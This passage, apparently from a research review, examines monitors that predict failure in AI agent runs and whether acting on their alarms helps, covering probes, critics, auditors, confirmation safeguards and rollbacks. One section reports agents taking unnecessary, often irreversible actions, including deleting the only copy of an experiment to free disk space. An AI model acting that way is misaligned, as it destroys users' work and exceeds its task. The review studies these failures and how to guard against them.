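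*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, that reads the description of the software problem and the last eight steps of the run. Its training included pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, at a similar stage. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when its scores are noisy. With a threshold set to wrongly stop about 5 percent of successful runs, it caught 30.5 percent of failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B. A control that only counted steps caught 19.8 percent.

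Other monitors use statistics about the agent's behaviour and ignore most of the text. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and execute, and records how often each type follows another. A classifier then predicts failure from features such as how unusual a run's transitions are. On complete runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 for the coding agent SWE-agent and 0.94 on a telecom customer-service benchmark.

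In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin measure how abstract each piece of an agent's reasoning is, from broad plans down to small details. The shape of the abstraction curve over a run predicted SWE-agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

Probes are simple classifiers that read the acting model's internal activations, so they require access to the model itself. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes can predict failure from the first round. The researchers tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B in TextCraft, where an agent makes an item by following recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model made 800 runs in each environment. After every round, the researchers applied logistic regression to a single layer's activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail.

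In TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. The signal came later in WebShop. Qwen3-1.7B's probe scored 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third. Llama's probe was near chance at first and became informative only after the second round. A classifier that used only easily observed signs, such as error messages and the agent's token probabilities, was barely better than chance after the first round.

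Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks absent from its training data. The probe therefore couldn't rely on memorising which tasks are hard, but it could still learn what hard tasks have in common.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a predictor can get a high AUROC largely by telling hard tasks from easy ones. In its example, an agent attempts two repair tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, without examining the run, gives 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second.

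The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the failed run has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower score and 0.5 if the two are tied:

| Failed run | Successful run | Number of pairs | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failed run scores higher | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Failed run scores lower | 0 |
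| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The total is 90 out of 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor could help someone decide which task to attempt, but it couldn't help them decide which runs of that task to stop.

The first figure is a pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks. The second is a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs by the same model on the same task. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, then

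pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of all other pairs

In the example, w is 0.18, but in a benchmark with thousands of tasks it is tiny. In one collection of 80,036 coding runs, it was 0.00025. If a monitor's within-task AUROC on those runs rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0001.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) had already reported this flaw in probes of mathematical reasoning. A small DeepSeek-R1 model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe that read the activations of an attempt's first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all the problems were pooled, close to an earlier published result. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance.

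The pooled figure also fell to 0.586 by the 16th token. If the probe had been detecting how an attempt was going, more reasoning should have helped it. Bulut attributes the drop to the activations losing information about the question as the model writes.

A problem's difficulty alone can predict whether a solution will fail as well as some published probes do. Across 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, predicting failure from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes had reported.

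Bulut did find an early signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

### Results within tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections in which the same model attempted the same task several times. A within-task AUROC can be computed only when a model both succeeded and failed at a task, which was true of 22 to 41 percent of the model-task pairs, depending on the collection.

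The largest collection contains runs by three Llama 3 models in SWE-agent. The classifiers used features of each run's first turns, such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools. The "difficulty oracle" in the last row is a comparison that ignores the current run and uses the model's failure rate on the task.

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
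| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle needs a record of other attempts, which a new task does not have. A predictor that used only the problem description and the name of the code repository reached a pooled AUROC of 0.598.

The within-task signal grows as runs proceed, but fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the rows compare different sets of runs. Among runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of shorter runs does not explain the rise up to that point. This comparison does not cover the further rise to 0.653.

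A classifier trained to rank runs of the same task did only slightly better, scoring 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Training on mixed tasks therefore does not fully explain the weak early results.

A second collection, of 67,074 runs by the stronger model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, showed no rise. From turn 2 to turn 20, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501, and pooled AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.67. The two collections still differed when the same features were used for both.

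Model capability may explain this. In a third collection, with 17 models, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66). Failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model, with an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each model has only about 59 same-task pairs, so the figures for individual models are uncertain, and values below 0.5 are probably due to chance. The Llama models showed the same trend, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. Weaker models may fail in more obvious ways, such as looping.

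In the third collection, a model's record on its other attempts at a task predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features of the entire current run raised this only to 0.923.

A model's activations could still contain warnings that its visible behaviour does not. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They fed the original tokens back through the models and trained linear probes on activations from four layers, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen.

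The method worked, since probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly and could recover an outcome deliberately added to the data. For Laguna, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but the test could have missed a weak signal of 0.53. The test also left out Laguna's longest runs to save memory, and a nonlinear probe might find more.

### Checkpoints that leak the future

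Some studies test a monitor after a fixed share of each run, such as the first quarter. Suppose successful runs last 20 turns and failed runs last 40. The first quarter is then 5 turns for a successful run and 10 for a failed one, so a program can separate them perfectly just by counting turns. A live monitor can't tell when a quarter of the run has passed, because the final length is still unknown.

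Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak by rebuilding the method of Cho and colleagues. The rebuilt method had an AUROC of 0.630 after 25 percent of each run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about the same amount to read. The final length of a run alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the apparent early warning probably came from knowing how long the run would last.

### Which positive claims survive?

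The rebuilt version of Cho and colleagues' monitor reproduced their result on complete SWE-agent runs, with a pooled AUROC of 0.806 compared with the original 0.799. But after one turn, its pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507. The original result therefore holds for ranking finished runs from different tasks, but not for warning early that a particular run will fail.

Nobody has tested whether the telecom figure of 0.94 holds when comparing attempts at the same task. On the same family of benchmarks, predicting failure from how often the model's other attempts at a task failed gave pooled AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90, so task difficulty could account for much of the telecom result too.

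Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran EarlyEval, a released system for predicting outcomes early, on the Qwen3-Coder runs, and it did no better. Its pooled AUROC was 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

The first-round probes in *Doomed from the Start* have not been tested on whether they can distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task. Ruan and colleagues have four or eight runs of every task, enough for such a test, but they report only figures pooled across tasks. The null results for other probes are a reason for doubt, especially about the first round, when the activations may mostly reflect the task. But those probes monitored larger models on software tasks. Ruan and colleagues' models have at most 7 billion parameters, and weaker models' failures seem easier to predict.

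The later rounds are more promising. In WebShop, the rise from 0.59 to 0.90 between the first and third rounds is hard to attribute to the shopping request, which the model had read before the first round. The rise could still reflect the difficulty of the task, since search results may show that a request is hard to satisfy.

Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report an AUROC of 0.89 but give no within-task figure. Another of their results is better evidence that their scores reflect the individual attempt and not only the question. Using the scores to choose among five attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at olympiad science questions raised the success rate from 58.2 to 68.0 percent, and scores that depended only on the question would not help with that choice. But this tested selecting answers, not warning of failure during a run, and the method did not work on a set of multiple-choice science questions or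 on reasoning by Qwen3-30B.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues' monitor has the most suitable design, because it learns partly from runs of the same task and waits until step 20, but their published tests pool different tasks. The full monitor caught 30.5 percent of failures, and a version without access to the recent steps caught 22.8 percent at the same false-alarm target. Much of the monitor's performance therefore seems to come from the problem description and the step count, though the recent steps clearly add something.

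A within-task test is impossible with the existing *StopLoss* data because each agent attempted each task only once. The monitors did not receive the task description, which makes a task's difficulty harder to recognise, but they could still infer it from the agent's actions and the resulting output.

### Detecting lock-in

Zhao and colleagues, who determined when the decisive errors occurred in terminal runs, tested whether a monitor could detect that a run had already passed lock-in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2,659 prefixes from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, without seeing how the runs ended. It was given only the task's name in one condition, and the core requirements as well in the other.

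The monitor was right in 82 percent of the cases where it reported lock-in, but it missed most of the runs that had locked in. Its recall, the share it detected, was 18.2 percent with only the name and 28.8 percent with the requirements. The benefit depended on the cause of the failure:

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with task name only (%) | Recall with requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 3 | 22 |
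| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 15 | 32 |
| Gaps in capability | 12 | 30 |
| External obstacle | 38 | 42 |

An external obstacle usually produces visible trouble, such as repeated error messages, but a run that neglects a requirement can look normal to a reader who hasn't seen the requirement. Somebody using a monitor could normally supply the task's requirements, so the higher figures are more relevant, though even then the monitor missed about seven in ten.

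Zhao and colleagues argue that the improvement did not come from guessing that hard-looking tasks would fail, because the monitor raised false alarms on only 2 to 3 percent of early prefixes from successful runs. This evidence is not conclusive, because successful runs come mostly from easier tasks, and a monitor that reacted to difficulty would also rarely flag them. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would be a better test.

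The alarms also came late. The median lead time before lock-in was zero, and the monitor flagged only 3.7 to 8.7 percent of failures before that point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the monitor lacks foresight, but they asked it whether lock-in had already happened, so an earlier alarm would have been wrong. A monitor that looked for the decisive error might warn earlier in some runs. But where that error and lock-in fell on the same step, it could warn earlier only by predicting a mistake the agent had not yet made.

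## Which steps are worth checking, and does stepping in help?

A monitor's alarm is useful only if acting on it does more good than harm. Even a good monitor sometimes raises an alarm in a run that would have succeeded, and interrupting that run can make it fail.

### The break-even calculation

Let f be the share of runs that would fail if left alone. The monitor raises an alarm in a share D of those runs and a false alarm in a share A of the others. The intervention that follows rescues a failing run with probability r and ruins a run that would have succeeded with probability d. The success rate then changes by

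fDr − (1 − f)Ad

Suppose f = 0.3, D = 0.8, A = 0.2, r = 0.2 and d = 0.4. Without intervention, 300 of 1,000 runs would fail. The monitor detects 240 of them, and the intervention rescues 48. The monitor also flags 140 of the 700 runs that would succeed, and the intervention ruins 56 of those. The success rate therefore falls by 0.8 percentage points, even though the monitor detects 80% of the failures. The table shows what happens when one part of the system improves.

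| Version | Runs rescued | Runs ruined | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 48 | 56 | −0.8 |
| Monitor detects every failure | 60 | 56 | +0.4 |
| Monitor raises half as many false alarms | 48 | 28 | +2.0 |
| Intervention rescues twice as often | 96 | 56 | +4.0 |
| Monitor makes no mistakes at all | 60 | 0 | +6.0 |

Even a perfect monitor gains only six points here, because the intervention rescues just one failing run in five.

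Intervening raises the success rate if the share of alarms that are correct exceeds d/(r + d). In the example, this threshold is 67 percent, but only 240 of the 380 alarms, or 63 percent, are correct. On harder tasks, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, and with f = 0.6, intervening would raise the success rate by 6.4 points.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

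In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in working agents. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor, called a critic, on 7,636 steps from HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and GAIA. On tasks absent from its training data, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94.

When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent, the software either rolled back the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and warned the agent that the action might lead to failure. The researchers tested each response with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones. The table shows the best and worst of these four variants for each agent.

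| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic (%) | Best variant (points) | Worst variant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
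| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The large losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are clear. Most of the other differences are small given the number of tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

Interventions often led to further interventions. When asked which star of "Roseanne" is in "Scream 2", Qwen-3-8B had the right answer at once, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The critic intervened again over the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent, which is enough to account for its entire drop in performance.

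In every run that an intervention ruined, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. The results therefore show that interrupting an agent about to give a correct answer can do harm, but they offer little evidence about interrupting a long run halfway through. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. However, when they allowed rollbacks only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B's success on ALFWorld fell to 4.3 percent, below its 5.8 percent without a critic. Delaying intervention to avoid harm on easy tasks may also remove its benefit on hard ones.

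The critic's AUROC pools different tasks, so it may partly reflect how hard the questions were rather than how well the critic identified when to intervene. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57 percent of the time without interventions, 51 percent with the critic intervening at its usual threshold, and 49 percent with interventions made at the same rate but at random steps.

Even if the critic had predicted failures perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. By the formula above, these gains imply that a rollback rescued only 11 to 18 percent of failing runs. More detailed feedback did not reliably help either. When the agent model wrote its own explanation of the problem in place of the standard warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

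### A test for when not to intervene

Vasudev and colleagues propose a trial on about 50 tasks before anyone switches a critic on. Each task is run with and without the critic. The trial gives the failure rate without the critic, the share of failed tasks that succeed with it, and the share of successful tasks that fail with it. These two shares already include the monitor's misses and false alarms, so they correspond to Dr and Ad. Intervention should help if

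f > Ad/(Dr + Ad)

In a trial with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the critic rescued about 12 percent of failed tasks and ruined about 56 percent of successful ones. At those rates, the critic raises overall success only if the agent would fail more than 82 percent of tasks without it. The agent failed 89 percent without the critic, so the critic was expected to help, and it did on the full set of 202 tasks.

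On the trial tasks, applying the formula is equivalent to checking whether the critic rescued more tasks than it ruined. The formula becomes useful when we expect the failure rate to change but the two shares to stay the same. However, both shares may well change with the type of task. They are also hard to estimate. An agent that succeeds 10.7 percent of the time solves only about five of 50 tasks, so each pass through the trial has about five successes that the critic could ruin.

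Chance alone can also make stepping in appear to rescue or ruin tasks. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of success on every task, running it again would turn 90 percent of its successes into failures and 10 percent of its failures into successes, with no net change on average. The overall change in success rate is therefore more informative than the share of failures rescued or the share of successes ruined. For example, an appendix to the paper reports 58 rescued and 13 ruined tasks for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA together, but none of the four variants raised GLM-4.7's success rate on either benchmark.

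### Actions that change the environment

A system can also limit interruptions by checking only the steps that can do lasting damage. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish mutating actions, which change something outside the agent (such as cancelling a booking), from actions that only gather information (such as looking one up). In their study of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop, mutating actions made up only 14 to 18 percent of steps.

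For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than a correct reference solution contains. They then estimated how much each extra or missing action reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Model | Tasks | Fall in odds per mutating action (%) | Fall in odds per read-only action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96 | 19 |
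| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 92 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | Airline | 91 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | Shop | 55 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 65 | 1 |

If a run starts with a 50 percent chance of success, a 96 percent fall in the odds lowers that chance to about 4 percent, while a 19 percent fall lowers it to about 45 percent.

These figures partly follow from how τ-bench scores a run, which depends largely on whether the final database is correct. An extra cancellation makes the database wrong, while an extra lookup doesn't change it. The figures also don't show where the mistake began. If an agent misreads a booking and then cancels it, the failure is attributed to the cancellation instead of the misreading.

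Rahman and colleagues found evidence that many wrong actions have earlier causes. Language models sorted 6,967 mistakes from software and terminal runs into new mistakes and consequences of earlier ones. Only 35 percent of mistakes in actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were new, compared with 69 percent of mistakes in reasoning. A check on an action may therefore come several steps after the first error, but it can still prevent the damage.

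The damage matters even when a run succeeds. In one of their examples, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, all of them unnecessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and agents acknowledged a risk in only 3 percent. A keyword search missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions, so a simple list of dangerous commands would be a poor safeguard.

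### Confirming an action before it happens

SABER is also the name of a safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built around mutating actions. Before each one, a second model restates the planned action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The second model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and selects the parts of the conversation that matter for the current request. The user has to answer a confirmation question in about one turn in six.

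The table gives success rates on a version of τ-bench in which the researchers had corrected wrong reference solutions and unclear instructions.

| Model | Airline, without SABER (%) | Airline, with SABER (%) | Shop, without SABER (%) | Shop, with SABER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 58.5 | 78.2 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

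The weakest model gained the most. SABER probably did less harm than the HotPotQA critic because a false alarm from SABER does little damage. If the planned action is right, the user says yes and the agent continues. The user also knows what the customer wants, so the user's answer can give the agent information it lacked, whereas a general warning gives it none.

New information from the user is only part of the explanation. In a separate test with Qwen3-235B on the airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58.0 to 68.0 percent, confirmation alone raised it to 68.7 percent, and the two together raised it to 78.7 percent. On the shop tasks, each worked slightly better alone than the two did together.

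Claude Sonnet 4 played the user in these tests. A real customer may approve a wrong action without reading the question carefully, especially after approving several correct ones. The tests also did not compare confirming mutating actions with confirming the same number of other steps, so they are better evidence that the safeguard as a whole works than that it works because of which steps it selects.

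### An auditor that reads every step

A safeguard for mutating actions can miss errors in a calculation or a plan. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter auditor to read a run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm identifying the decisive error and the agent responsible.

Part of the auditor's training used pairs of prefixes, one ending just before a decisive error and the other just after it. The auditor had to let the first continue and flag the second. It then learned, through reinforcement learning, to name the exact step of the error, with a smaller reward the further its answer was from the labelled step.

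On held-out runs, the auditor raised a false alarm in 2.4 percent of successful runs and identified the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5 percent of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models tested, raised false alarms in 43.2 percent of successful runs and identified the exact step in 54.0 percent of failed ones.

The difference in false alarms would matter far more than the difference in accuracy. If the failure rate and intervention are the same as in the first example, and only alarms that name the exact step count as detections, the auditor would raise success by 2.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lower it by 8.9. Even if DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected every failure, success would fall by about 6 points.

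However, the researchers had excluded successful runs with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal from this test. Successful runs often contain errors that the agent repairs, as 71 percent of those in the terminal study did, so the auditor would probably raise more false alarms in practice. Some of the failed runs also contained planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones.

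On Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs, Zhang and colleagues report that the auditor identified the right step 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 43 runs, so they may cover only the runs in which each model raised an alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of errors, but a larger share of the auditor's alarms were right. The study did not test whether acting on the alarms rescued any runs.

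### How well general models locate hidden failures

Rahman and colleagues tested six general models on 1,423 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The models could read each run to the end, which a live monitor cannot do. Even so, the best model found the exact first mistake in only 26.8 percent of flawed software runs and 32.3 percent of flawed terminal runs. Many wrong answers were close. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9 percent of the software runs but came within three steps in 48.7 percent.

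The models also had trouble telling flawed runs from clean ones. In software repair, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of flawed runs, but the published totals imply that it also flagged 55 percent of clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32 percent of flawed runs and 17 percent of clean ones. At the rescue and ruin rates in the first example, neither model's flags would be correct often enough to justify intervening, even though half of these runs were flawed.

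Three quarters of the runs on the terminal tasks were flawed, so flagging every run would have earned an F1 score of about 86 percent. F1 combines the share of flawed runs a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. The models' results look much better on these tasks, but their highest score was 88.2 percent, only about 2 points above that baseline. GPT-5.5 came close to flagging every run, as it flagged about 80 percent of the clean ones.

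The researchers then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on labelled software and terminal runs. It located first mistakes better than the much larger general models did. They used it to choose among finished runs, not to interrupt agents.

### Choosing between attempts

Choosing among several finished attempts avoids disrupting the agent, because the agent never receives the verifier's output. When Scout picked one finished run per task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 90.2 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 78.0 percent with Scout and 75.6 to 76.8 percent for single attempts by three frontier models. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which may explain the larger gain on Terminal-Bench.

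In the HotPotQA experiments, too, always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised success by 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than perfectly timed rollbacks would have for each of the three agents. A real verifier would sometimes choose wrongly, and two full runs take about twice as much compute as one. If the runs make payments or delete files, the system also has to keep their effects separate until it has chosen one.

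Liao and colleagues reduce the cost by choosing before the attempts are finished. Their method for mathematics and science problems has four steps:

1. The model starts 64 solutions to the same problem and writes the first 512 tokens of each.
2. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each opening.
3. The model finishes only the 16 solutions with the highest scores.
4. The most common answer among those 16 becomes the final answer.

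In tests with four reasoning models, finishing only some of 64 solutions and discarding the rest after their openings matched the accuracy of voting over all 64, with up to 70 percent less computation. If a full solution averages 8,192 tokens, finishing all 64 takes about 524,000 tokens. Finishing 16 and stopping the other 48 after their openings takes about 156,000, which is 70 percent less.

Most of the saving comes from finishing fewer solutions. Voting over 16 random solutions would save 75 percent, so scoring the openings helps only if the chosen 16 are more accurate than a random 16. Discarding one promising opening does little harm because 16 solutions remain for the vote. The method only needs to rank attempts at the same problem, so its scores don't have to be comparable between easy and hard problems.

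Checks could also target branching tokens, but finding them requires a lot of computation.

### Stopping a run early

Stopping a failing run helps only by freeing tokens for another attempt. Suppose a full run uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. After 20,000 tokens, finishing the run would take another 80,000, which would give a 40 percent chance of success if spent on new runs instead. Stopping therefore helps only if the monitor can detect that this run's chance has fallen below 40 percent, and a monitor that barely separates good runs from bad ones can seldom do that.

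Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping by replaying recorded software runs. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible within a fixed token budget. A policy chose a task and drew one of its recorded runs at random. All of the run's tokens counted against the budget unless a monitor stopped it, in which case only the tokens used up to that point counted.

Choosing tasks well made a large difference. With a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of the 500 tasks on average. A policy that started with another model's success rates, updated them as it went, and favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162. Using the true success rates would have solved 173.

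This comparison somewhat overstates the better policy's advantage, because that policy was given the average cost of each task from the recorded runs. Success rates from another model can also be misleading. In a second collection, a policy that started without them solved 52.5 tasks, compared with 46.1 for one that used them. Because the method spends little on hard tasks, it suits a long list of interchangeable tasks but would not help somebody who needs one particular hard task done.

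Stopping runs after five turns did not help. Depending on the budget, using the monitor alone led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks by difficulty and cost. It also led to no more solved tasks than taking the tasks in turn. When the monitor was combined with choosing by difficulty and cost, 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks were solved than without it, which is consistent with no effect.

The researchers then simulated better monitors to find out how good one must be for early stopping to help. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 this early in a run. In the second collection, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and became useful only at 25 million. With a small budget, there are still many easy tasks to attempt, so choosing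 the right tasks matters more than saving tokens by stopping runs early.

These thresholds apply to stopping after five turns in replayed runs. The monitor by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, which waits 20 steps, restarts the run after an alarm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite token savings of 14.6 to 20.4 percent for this monitor, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A restart removes earlier mistakes from the agent's context, but also discards any correct work and cannot undo a message the agent has already sent.

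### Rolling back and rechecking

A rollback keeps the work done before an error, but only helps if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues had Claude judge, for each of 95 failed multi-agent runs, whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. In the remaining four, the error had also spread to shared state, which restoring the agent's own state would not undo.

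Claude made these judgements by reading the logs, and nobody reran the agents. Some of the 35 might have failed again after a rollback, and some of the 56 might have succeeded, since a model that samples its output can write a different plan the second time.

Claude also judged which kinds of control could have both detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected. Several controls could qualify for the same run, and one was marked as the most direct. The table shows a selection.

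| Control | Runs it could have reached (%) | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 74 | 11 |
| Fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38 | 20 |
| Human review | 33 | 0 |
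| Saving and restoring earlier states | 1 | 0 |

The 1 percent figure for saved states is consistent with the 35 runs above, because a saved state cannot detect an error and something else has to trigger the rollback.

The 74 percent of these runs that an independent judge "could have reached" are those where the evidence was there to read. Measured results were less encouraging, as the general models tested by Rahman and colleagues often missed the mistake or located it in the wrong place. Because all 95 runs had failed, the percentages also can't show how often a judge would raise false alarms or how much harm those would do.

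Rechecking a belief against the environment should do little harm, because a correct belief passes the check. In the earlier website example, where GPT-5 worked in the wrong folder, a command that prints the current folder would have exposed the mistake immediately. If the agent had been in the right folder, the command would only have added one step.
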